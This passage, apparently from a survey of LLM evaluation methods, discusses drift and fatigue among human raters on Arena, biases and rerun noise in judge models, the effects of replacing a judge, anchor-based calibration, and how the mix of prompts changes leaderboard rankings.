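### Returning voters and newcomers

Individual voters on Arena became harsher over time, so the arrival of voters who are harder to please cannot fully explain the harsher ratings. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters over at least a month and found that the same voter's rate of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs of models rose by 1.90 points a month. In 3,437 cases, a voter had judged the same pair more than a month apart. Those verdicts became harsher by 2.30 points a month, although the smaller sample makes this figure less certain.

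Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Among people's first recorded votes on the same frozen pairs, rejections rose by 1.25 points for each month later that people arrived. These people had little or no history on Arena, so they had probably formed their expectations elsewhere.

Practice on the site seems to have played a smaller part. In any given month, voters who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.6 points more likely to choose "both are bad". When the researchers held the number of earlier votes constant, returning voters still became harsher by 1.50 points a month. The site chose which models each voter saw, and seeing a better model in one comparison had no measurable effect on the voter's verdict in the next.

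These results fit a standard that rises slowly as people get used to better AI. However, a "voter" here is a network address, which several people in an office can share and an internet provider can reassign, so some of the change within a "voter" may be a change of person. The record also doesn't show which other chatbots people had used. The average rating of Arena's models rose in almost a straight line over these months, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from anything else that grew at the same time.

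The record ends in August 2024, before reasoning models reached the public. Standards may have risen faster since then, or levelled off.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others use weaker AI for similar tasks, then everyone judges the same saved answers. Including answers with known errors would show whether people had raised their threshold or had started noticing more errors.

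### How rejections can change a rating

A rise in "both are bad" votes can change the ratings even if people's preferences between answers stay the same, depending on how the rating formula counts those votes. Suppose "tie" and "both are bad" each count as half a win for both models, and the stronger model always takes two thirds of the decisive votes. The numbers below are invented, but the fall in decisive votes is about as large as the one on frozen pairs between January and August 2024.

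| | Lenient voters | Harsher voters |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive votes | 70% | 55% |
| Wins for the stronger model | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Wins for the weaker model | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| "Tie" or "both are bad" | 30% | 45% |
| Stronger model's score, counting half-wins | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| Rating gap | 83 points | 64 points |
| Rating gap from decisive votes alone | 120 points | 120 points |

The gap shrinks by 19 points although neither the models nor anyone's preference between them has changed. A leaderboard's order would stay the same if all its gaps shrank in proportion, but models collect their votes at different times. Suppose one model met a weaker opponent while voters were lenient, and an equally good model met the same opponent after voters had become harsher. The first would lead the opponent by 83 points and the second by 64, so the first would rank higher. The effect on a real leaderboard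 should be smaller, because models share many opponents and their voting periods overlap.

Arena's older code counted the two kinds of vote alike. An excerpt in the online discussion *Human level representation?* gives each model half a win in either case. The current code probably does the same. LMArena published an example that feeds the July 2025 votes into the rating calculation without removing the "both are bad" ones, but the announcement doesn't state what weight they receive.

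Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from those votes, instead codes a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Dropping both kinds of vote would keep the gap in the example at 120 points, but would discard the information that the answers were unacceptable. Chen and colleagues recommend a better solution, which is to ask every time both which answer is better and whether the answers are good enough. The ranking could then use the first question, and the second could measure satisfaction.

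### Fatigue within a session

Fatigue acts over hours rather than months, and the clearest evidence comes from tasks with right answers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. The researchers selected them for this decline, so the nine cases can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that attention checks can miss it. The researchers also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

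Tired annotators may also start repeating labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in batches six and seven. An increase from 1.5 to 1.8 means repeating the previous label 44% of the time instead of 33%. Two of the three annotators changed consistently, and long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. Runs would also lengthen if the later batches contained more texts of one kind, so longer runs are a possible sign of fatigue rather than proof of it.

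There is little direct evidence on preference annotators. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, had 15 professionals judge pairs of answers in three formats, five per format. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators had to choose one of the two answers, by 0.06 on a five-point scale and by 0.03 with Du's own method, in which they used sliders to show support and opposition. The paper doesn't explain how it measured this decline, and groups of five are too small to separate the effect of the format from differences between people. The result makes fatigue in preference work plausible, but the hourly rates of decline aren't reliable enough to set shift lengths.

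LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes in mid-2025 were the first in their conversation, while the longest conversation had 118 votes. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Voters may have tired, but later votes also concern longer conversations, which some models may handle better, and Arena's data can't separate these two explanations.

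Tired annotators who click at random only add noise, but those who fall back on length or neat formatting favour models whose answers are longer or neater. Showing comparisons in a random order at least prevents one model's answers from all being rated at the end of a shift.

### Detecting drift with hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is a comparison that an annotator has already judged, mixed in with new ones without telling them. Some verdicts will change even if nobody's standard has moved. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reported 32% test–retest disagreement after only three days, so the same rate after six months would not be evidence of drift.

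Annotator drift appears when more verdicts change in one direction than in the other. Suppose annotators repeat 2,000 comparisons after six months. In 200 cases, they reject both answers after accepting at least one the first time, and in 80 cases they do the reverse. The 280 changes are a 14% disagreement rate. The difference of 120 is the drift, a rise of 6 percentage points in rejections, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. With only 80 repeated comparisons and the same disagreement rate, the margin would be about 8 points, too wide to detect a rise of this size.

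To find drift in the choice between two answers, researchers also have to decide which direction of change to count. The software assigns the labels A and B at random, so a switch from A to B has no consistent meaning. Researchers could instead compare how often people switch from the longer answer to the shorter one with how often they switch the other way. This would reveal a growing dislike of long answers even if the total number of switches stayed the same.

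*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) used hidden repeats to check for drift in a different kind of judgment. Two experienced researchers marked each use of "rather than" in 1,000 sentences, mostly from recent papers on language technology, as annoying or legitimate. The software showed each of them 80 early sentences again under new identifiers. One gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which gives no sign of drift.

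The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this doesn't look like fatigue. The rise could also be luck, since a trend this strong across the annotator's work would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The repeats couldn't directly test for a shift between batches because they compared early and late sentences from the same batch. To detect drift over months, researchers have to repeat items from the beginning of the period at its end.

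This kind of check is easy with paid annotators, because their employer knows who they are and chooses what they see. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so a site like Arena would also have to ask them to judge saved comparisons.

### Correcting drift with anchors

An anchor is fixed material that people rejudge in each period. If verdicts on the anchor change, researchers can subtract that change from the verdicts on everything else. Suppose a model's share of "both are bad" votes rises from 14% in January to 24% in June, while the anchor's share rises by 9 points. Subtracting those 9 points puts the model's June share at 15% by January's standard, so most of its apparent decline disappears.

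Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Seventeen of them had a statistically significant rise in rejections. A company tracking its own model this way would have concluded it was getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly changes using only pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted those changes from the model's votes. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

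Since no model's own votes went into its correction, this is good evidence that the drift was largely common to all the models. It doesn't show that people caused the drift. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would also have risen for all the models together, and the subtraction would have removed that rise just as well. Removing it is an advantage for someone who only wants to know whether one model has changed.

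To isolate the annotators, the anchor has to include the prompt as well as the two answers, because frozen models keep receiving new prompts. If verdicts on these saved pairs are steady while those on frozen models become harsher, the prompts or the way companies run the models have probably changed. If both become harsher, the annotators have probably changed. Once nearly everyone rejects both answers in an old pair, that pair can't show any further rise in rejections, so newer anchors have to run alongside the old ones for a while before replacing them.

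Fixing one model's rating is also called anchoring, but it doesn't correct for annotator drift. LMArena tracked scores over time by holding an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. This only adds the same constant to every rating. If voters come to dislike something about Mixtral's style, every other model appears to improve.

Drift in people's choices between answers is harder to correct than drift in rejections. A higher threshold for acceptable answers affects most models in a similar way, so a single monthly correction can remove much of the drift. But a growing preference for short answers helps some models and hurts others, so the same correction won't work for all of them. Anchors could still reveal the change if they included pairs that differ mainly in length. The simplest remedy would be to rank models only on recent votes, which holds them to the same standard but makes the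 ratings less certain.

### When drift is worth keeping

Correcting for drift treats the earlier standard as the right one, which it sometimes isn't. Someone who asked a chatbot for a short function in 2023 may now want it to change a whole program. If an answer that was once good enough no longer meets users' needs, the harsher rating is accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest publishing both the current figure and one adjusted to a fixed standard.

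A developer who wants to know whether an update made a model worse needs the figure based on the fixed standard, because otherwise rising expectations could look like a fault in the update. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff needs the figure based on the current standard, since the staff won't judge the chatbot by the standards of two years ago.

Whether to adjust for drift also depends on its cause. If voters have learned to spot invented facts, their later verdicts are better than their earlier ones, and adjusting them back to 2023 would restore the old mistake. Adjusting for fatigue makes more sense, because a tired annotator's verdict doesn't reflect anyone's needs. Arena's votes can't show how much of the rise in rejections came from new needs, more careful reading or impatience, so publishing only the adjusted figure would be a mistake.

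The same choice arises in training. An "acceptable" label from 2023 doesn't mean quite the same as one from 2024, so a developer who pools the two trains the model on a mixture of standards. If the model is meant to satisfy current users, it makes sense to give recent labels more weight or have people rejudge a sample of the old answers, and both options require a date on every label.

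## Judge models as annotators: bias, repeatability and replacement

A judge model avoids two causes of drift in human annotators, fatigue and the higher expectations that come from months of using better chatbots. But the same judge model can give a different verdict on the same two answers on a second run, and the standards it applies can change suddenly when its developer replaces it.

### Running a judge model

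Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that began as a selection of Arena users' questions, uses the usual procedure. The tested model and a fixed baseline answer every prompt. The judge model then receives the prompt, the two answers and instructions. The default instructions are to write its own answer first, compare the other two with it and correct their mistakes, then consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. The judge explains its reasoning and ends with one of five labels, which mark either answer as "significantly better" or "slightly better", or the two as tied.

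Judge models often favour one position, so the software runs every comparison twice and swaps the answers the second time. To turn the labels into a number, Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, codes them from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring the tested model, and averages the two verdicts on each prompt. The model's score is then:

score = 50 + 25 × average verdict over all prompts

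A score of 50 means the two models are level. Arena-Hard's own formula is a weighted win rate that counts a "significantly better" verdict as three wins, a "slightly better" verdict as one win and a tie as half a win.

Comparing each model with a baseline saves money, because ten models need only ten sets of comparisons, while comparing every pair of models would take 45. But two models that both beat an old baseline nearly every time get nearly the same score, even if one is clearly better than the other.

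### Position, length and family

Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, found that eight models tested in 2025 chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. If two models were evenly matched, that bias would add about 78 rating points to the one always shown second, compared with about 5 points from the slight bias among Arena's human voters. Telling the judge to avoid position bias doesn't reliably help. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", this instruction increased the preference for the second answer by more than five percentage points. Judging each pair in both orders is safer, because a judge that always picks the second answer then produces a tie.

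More capable judges still show bias, but less of it. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% of those from four releases of MiniMax. A measure of how far meaningless padding swayed the judge fell from 54.7% to about 13%.

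Answer length can still determine a judge's ranking. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had three judges compare ten models' answers with a baseline's. All three ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only the prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the baseline's, two of the three judges ranked Claude higher.

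Judges also tend to favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. On average, its eight judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than this comparison would predict. Points were a less reliable guide to this bias than ranks. The judge that appeared harshest on its own answers by points still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, perhaps because it marked all answers strictly.

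Weaker evidence suggests that judges also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a preference for models from the judge's own family even after adjusting for answer quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of models based on Qwen. If each pairing were a coin toss, at least nine would be positive about 7% of the time. It still seems sensible to choose a judge from a family that isn't in the ranking.

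### Rerunning the same comparison

Yorke's October 2026 experiment separates the effect of a judge's instructions from the noise of running it again. It used 500 Arena-Hard prompts on coding and maths, with one saved answer to each from GPT-4.1 mini and one from the baseline, o3-mini. Only the setup of the judge, GPT-4.1, varied. Yorke combined three choices to make eight setups:

- the default criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
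- reasoning before the verdict, or the label alone
- no description of the task, or a sentence calling it coding assistance

The default setup ran three times and the others twice, all on the same day. Yorke set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable next word. An "outcome" in the table is a win, a loss or a tie for GPT-4.1 mini on one prompt, after averaging the two orders.

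| Judge's instructions | Average score | Outcomes that differed from the default | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.45 | – | 21.2% |
| Coding description | 53.87 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.36 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Label only, coding description | 49.92 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
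| Label only, accuracy first | 49.48 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Label only, accuracy first, coding description | 49.74 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

The three default runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, so rerunning the judge moved the score by about one point. But any two of these runs disagreed on about a fifth of the outcomes.

The score barely moved because the changes went in both directions. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 in o3-mini's. If all 105 had moved one step along the five labels in the same direction, the score would have changed by 5.3 points. The net difference of seven prompts, at one step each, would change it by only 0.4. The actual change was 1.2 points, because some prompts moved more than one step or less than one, and others moved without changing the winner.

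Most of the unstable prompts were close calls. Where a separate run had produced an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% where that run had shown a clear preference. A win turned into a loss on only 2.0% of prompts. The ten people who rejudged questions from their own ChatGPT histories reversed their preference 32% of the time, so GPT-4.1 looks steadier than they were. However, they judged different material from GPT-4.1, and their two verdicts were three days apart.

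### Changing the judge's instructions

Asking for the label alone changed 41.6% of outcomes, but an average of 13.4% changed when Yorke simply reran the default and label-only setups. That leaves 28.2 percentage points for the change of instructions. Most of the changes were new ties. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Extra ties pull the score towards 50, which could explain most of its 4.09-point fall.

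The label-only judge was also much more repeatable, but this doesn't make it a better judge, since one that called every pair a tie would be perfectly repeatable. We also can't attribute the difference to the missing explanation alone, because the label-only instructions left out the steps of writing a reference answer and correcting mistakes too.

Putting accuracy first changed the outcome on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than reruns did, but moved the score by only half a point. The coding description added 3.8 percentage points, mostly on the maths prompts, which it misdescribed.

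Yorke could check a few verdicts directly. In a May 2026 run, the default setup gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples in its prompt over one that passed all three. A repeat in August reversed the verdict. One case can't establish how often such mistakes happen, but it shows that verdicts can change between runs even when the choice isn't just a matter of taste.

The noise matters most to a developer who uses individual verdicts as training data. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome through all 17 runs. A leaderboard depends on the average, which is steadier, but the three default runs still placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Yorke deliberately chose two evenly matched models, so outcomes should change less often when one model is clearly better.

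Rewording a judge model's instructions can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each set of instructions, which people agreed asked for the same thing. Five judge models used them to give yes-or-no verdicts or scores, not to compare pairs. When the wording was unchanged, the judges agreed with themselves almost perfectly, at 0.89 on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. When the wording varied, agreement fell to 0.24 or 0.40, depending on which of the study's averages is used. Human annotators who worked from the same versions reached 0.80. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the judges more consistent but required more calls.

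### How often leaderboard places change

Ayyagari's September 2026 study shows how rerun noise affects a whole leaderboard. Four judges, also run at temperature zero, each assessed ten models' saved answers ten times. They compared each answer with a baseline answer on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. The table shows how often two identical runs disagreed about a single comparison or, for MT-Bench, about which of two models scored higher on a question.

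| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |

Ayyagari suspects that the disagreements arise because servers process many customers' requests together. This grouping can slightly change how a computer rounds its sums, and a tiny difference may change which of two nearly equally probable words the model outputs.

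These rates are well below Yorke's 21.2%. Yorke suggests that the format of the verdict may matter most, since the label-only setups fall within Ayyagari's range. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before their verdict, so the format can't be the whole reason. The choice of opponents seems at least as important, because Ayyagari compared newer models with 2023 versions of GPT-4, and many of those comparisons probably had an obvious winner.

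No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, and each judge ranked the same model first in all ten runs. With Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five also stayed the same. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Haiku's top five often changed too, even though its verdicts almost never did, because the fifth and sixth models were practically tied.

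Averaging many runs of a judge would remove this noise, but it wouldn't separate most neighbouring models. Ayyagari calculated that even with a perfectly repeatable judge, five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard would be statistically indistinguishable, because another sample of 500 prompts might reverse their order. Adding prompts would therefore help more than rerunning the judge.

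Repeated voting doesn't correct most of a judge's mistakes either. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B several times on LLMBar and took the majority vote. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, and the runs mostly made the same errors. Combining different judge models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

### When one judge replaces another

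Judge version shift affects all of a judge's verdicts at once, so its effects needn't cancel as rerun noise does. Yang and colleagues studied it on four datasets. Three contained pairwise comparisons with known human verdicts, and the fourth used a three-level score. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. But no judge was best on all four datasets, and none of the steps between MiniMax releases made a statistically reliable difference, so a newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

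Replacing the judge can also change many individual outcomes while barely moving the average. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the May runs, GPT-4.1 mini's score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, about twice as many as on a rerun. In Ayyagari's Arena-Hard data, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about five of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, while two runs of Sonnet 4.5 typically disagreed on about two. Ayyagari's limit on answer length cut off some longer answers, which may have added to the disagreement between judges.

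The other two studies of judge replacement used scores. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese-language essays written for practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale of 0 to 1,000. All five changes of version shifted the average mark by more than chance would explain:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
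| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer judges were therefore not consistently harsher. Each of the 12 judges' marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human marks, so these shifts would not have been visible from the correlations.

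A uniform shift of this kind matters much less for pairwise comparisons, because a judge that takes 133 points off every essay still ranks any two essays in the same order. A new judge affects a leaderboard built from pairs mainly by putting answers in a different order.

### Why a constant correction can fail

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three things that can change when a new judge arrives. They describe a judge's score as:

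score = g(weights × qualities + offset)

The qualities might be a research proposal's originality and evidence. The weights are how much each quality matters to the judge, the offset raises or lowers all scores, and g converts the total into a mark. If only the offset changes, the ranking stays the same and a simple correction works. If the weights change, some items switch places in the ranking. If g becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same mark.

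Suppose the old judge gives originality and evidence equal weight, while the new one counts evidence three times as much as originality:

| Proposal | Originality | Evidence | Old judge's score | New judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The average score is 6.5 with both judges, so a correction based on the average would change nothing. But the old judge scored A higher, and the new one scores B higher. No correction that keeps higher scores above lower ones, such as adding a constant to every score, can restore the old order.

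Zhang and Yang found all three kinds of change when they had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. The table shows the shift in standard deviations and how many proposals in the old version's top 30% dropped out of the new version's.

| Change of judge | Average shift | Top 30% replaced | Part beyond rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
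| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average shift was small and could be chance, but it combined large changes in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Any constant added to correct the scores of the weak proposals would have increased the error on the strong ones.

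The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so the problem was limited to the final score. Rewording the instructions partly fixed this, and the same model scored code reviews normally.

### Withholding, rescoring or calibrating

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on 48 anchors, some of them with known flaws, before it scores anything that matters. The test takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

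1. Can the new judge still tell items apart? If more than half its scores have the same value, or it barely separates sound items from flawed ones, withhold it.
2. Has the order changed? If the old and new judges agree less about the order than each agrees with its own rerun, rescore the old items with the new judge or keep using the old one.
3. Has only the level changed? If so, and more than 10% of items land on the other side of the pass mark, calibrate the scores on the anchors.

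The order of the questions matters because calibration can't restore differences that the new judge no longer records, or return items to their old ranking.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new cases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the anchor results indicated that the new judge was stricter and needed calibration. On the full set of proposals, calibration reduced disagreement about which ones passed from 33% to 19%. The anchor results also indicated a need for calibration when one DeepSeek model replaced another, but nobody checked this on a larger set. The three kinds of change can also occur together. Zhang and Yang describe the Qwen update as mainly a change of level, yet on the full set its two versions agreed less with each other than each did with its own reruns.

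Even when calibration is the right choice, it leaves much of the error in place. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human marks to estimate each judge's average error and subtract it. The typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, and a more flexible correction reduced it to 154. Subtracting the average error removed each judge's general harshness or leniency but not its differences from human marks on particular essays. Twenty essays marked by both versions of a judge were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, but the 19-point shift needed about 100.

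Developers can't always keep using the same judge model. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, and Ayyagari also lost access to an older Gemini model. A developer who wants to compare results across years should save the answers so that a new judge can reassess them all.

The rule needs some changes for pairs. A developer should withhold a judge that calls nearly every anchor pair a tie, because this is equivalent to giving every item the same score. If a judge picks different winners more often than reruns do, the developer should rejudge the old pairs. A uniform change in severity cancels within each pair and needs no correction.

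### Whether the system or the judge has drifted

When a company uses a judge model to monitor its chatbot, a fall in scores can mean that the chatbot has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, which are 200 saved answers that also have human scores. The judge rescores one anchor after every five new items. Changes in the chatbot can't affect the saved answers, so if the judge's scores on them move relative to the human scores, the judge has changed.

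Li runs two alarms. The main alarm detects falling scores on new answers, and the anchor alarm detects a change in the gap between judge and human scores on the anchors. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within 300 items after the main alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within 300 items, the method attributes the change to the chatbot.

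The anchor alarm works like a series of bets. The software starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each rescored anchor that the gap has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Ten such series run side by side, one for each direction of change in each of five qualities, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. The usual method runs a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. In Li's simulations, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because each new test was another chance for a false alarm.

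When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Li's method correctly identified the judge as the cause of the score change in all 60 runs. This test was partly easy because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm only reacts to falling scores. In a harder test, stricter instructions to the old judge made the chatbot appear to get worse, and the method attributed this to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

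In half of those 120 runs, the chatbot had also got worse. The method is meant to attribute the change to the judge in these cases, because a judge that has changed can't be used to tell whether the chatbot has changed too. The chatbot's owner would have to fix the judge and then check the chatbot again. When only the chatbot had got worse, the method attributed the change to the chatbot in 41 of 60 runs and to the judge in two, and missed it in 17.

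Using fewer anchors and rescoring them less often saves money, but can make a change in the judge look like a change in the chatbot. When Li simulated a change of judge with 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs. With the full set, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60. These experiments used scores, but saved pairs with human votes could serve as anchors for a judge that compares answers.

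### Whether judges measure more than taste

A judge model's verdicts could be repeatable and still measure style. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), using questions with known answers from five benchmarks, including school maths, graduate-level science and short factual questions. On each benchmark, they ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy, then ranked them again by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pairwise verdicts from judge models.

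The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means identical orders. On four of the five benchmarks, only 6–9% of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. Correcting for style and for judges' preference for their own answers made little difference. On short factual questions, having a weak judge compare answers instead of marking each one right or wrong halved the error in its ranking of models.

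In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so accuracy couldn't decide the judge's verdict. Rankings based only on these pairs still correlated with accuracy at 0.68, compared with about 0.80 for all pairs. More accurate models apparently also write answers that look better to a judge. Repetitive text cut an answer's chance of winning from 81% to 29% in these pairs, but had no such effect when only one answer was right.

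This is good evidence that judges' rankings reflect more than taste when a question has a right answer, but weaker evidence about requests for advice or a story, which have none. Most people want a leaderboard to separate the top models, and judges could fail at that even if they order a wide range of models correctly.

### Weighting judges by reliability

If several judges vote, some will be better than others at telling good answers from bad ones. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as *am-ELO* adds an ability parameter for each human annotator.

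Unlike ability in *am-ELO*, reliability can't be negative. A judge that often disagrees with the others can therefore lose its influence, but the method never reverses its votes. The method fixes the scale by requiring the strengths to add up to zero and the reliabilities to multiply to one.

In simulations where some judges were more reliable than others, confidence intervals that ignored the difference missed the true strengths more often as the number of votes grew, because the intervals shrank while the bias remained. Accounting for each judge's reliability kept the intervals accurate.

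Xu and colleagues also had ten judges compare answers from 20 early Chatbot Arena models. The ranking had a correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking from human votes when the judges were weighted, and 0.9699 when they all counted equally. Three swaps between neighbouring models would produce the higher figure, while the lower one corresponds to about twenty. Weighting the judges clearly helped on this dataset, but it is hard to know from one small set of models how much it would help elsewhere.

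Xu and colleagues present GPT-4's rise from third place to first as a correction, but the weighted votes show a tie with Claude-v1. GPT-4's strength was 0.728, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.941, and Claude-v1's was 0.725, so GPT-4 led by about half a rating point.

As in *am-ELO*, the measure of reliability is agreement with the overall ranking. If most judges prefer long answers, a judge that ignores length may therefore lose influence. Testing the judges on pairs where only one answer is correct would show whether the most heavily weighted judges are also the most accurate.

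## How the mix of prompts changes the ranking

The ranking of two models can depend on which prompts they answer, even when the judges are perfectly consistent. A rating is an average over a prompt mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of prompt in an evaluation. Saying which model is better therefore requires specifying the mix.

Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60% of everyday prompts but on only 35% of multi-step requests, which need several dependent steps, so that an early mistake spoils the rest. X's overall win rate depends on how common each kind is:

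X's win rate = 60% × everyday share + 35% × multi-step share

| Multi-step share | X's win rate | X's lead over Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 points |
| 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| 40% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 45% | −35 points |
| 100% | 35% | −108 points |

The models and everyone's preferences are the same in every row. Collecting more votes would only narrow the interval around the answer for one mix of prompts.

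Near the middle of the table, each extra percentage point of multi-step requests lowers X's rating by about 1.7 points. A change of four percentage points in the mix would move the gap by about seven points, the size of Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on Arena in November 2026. For many real pairs of models, the gap probably varies less between kinds of prompt than it does for X and Y.

### What people ask on Arena

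Arena's mix of prompts depends on what its visitors choose to type. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. They had a language model describe each prompt briefly, grouped similar descriptions into 400 clusters and arranged the clusters into 53 categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, well above Caoui's 17% for maths and coding. The two counts cover different languages and use different category definitions, which heavily affect the size of each category.

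The labels can also change over time. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) classed about 20% of a million prompts as hard. In mid-2025, LMArena put the share of Arena's prompts at about a third. It also reported more coding and less maths, creative writing and instruction following. But LMArena had replaced the language model that labels the prompts, and the new one applied a much stricter definition of instruction following. The change of model explains most of the fall in that category and may have affected others. To track the mix reliably, a site has to relabel its old prompts whenever it changes the labelling model.

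Arena's categories also overlap, since one prompt can be both a coding prompt and a hard one. For this reason, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) ranks models on the overall votes rather than by category. Anyone who wants to weight prompts by category first has to sort them into groups that don't overlap.

A different group of users would submit different prompts. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that people in science and engineering on Scale AI's site mainly asked for help solving problems, while lawyers often asked for drafts. Profession was also related to which models people preferred.

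### Repeated prompts

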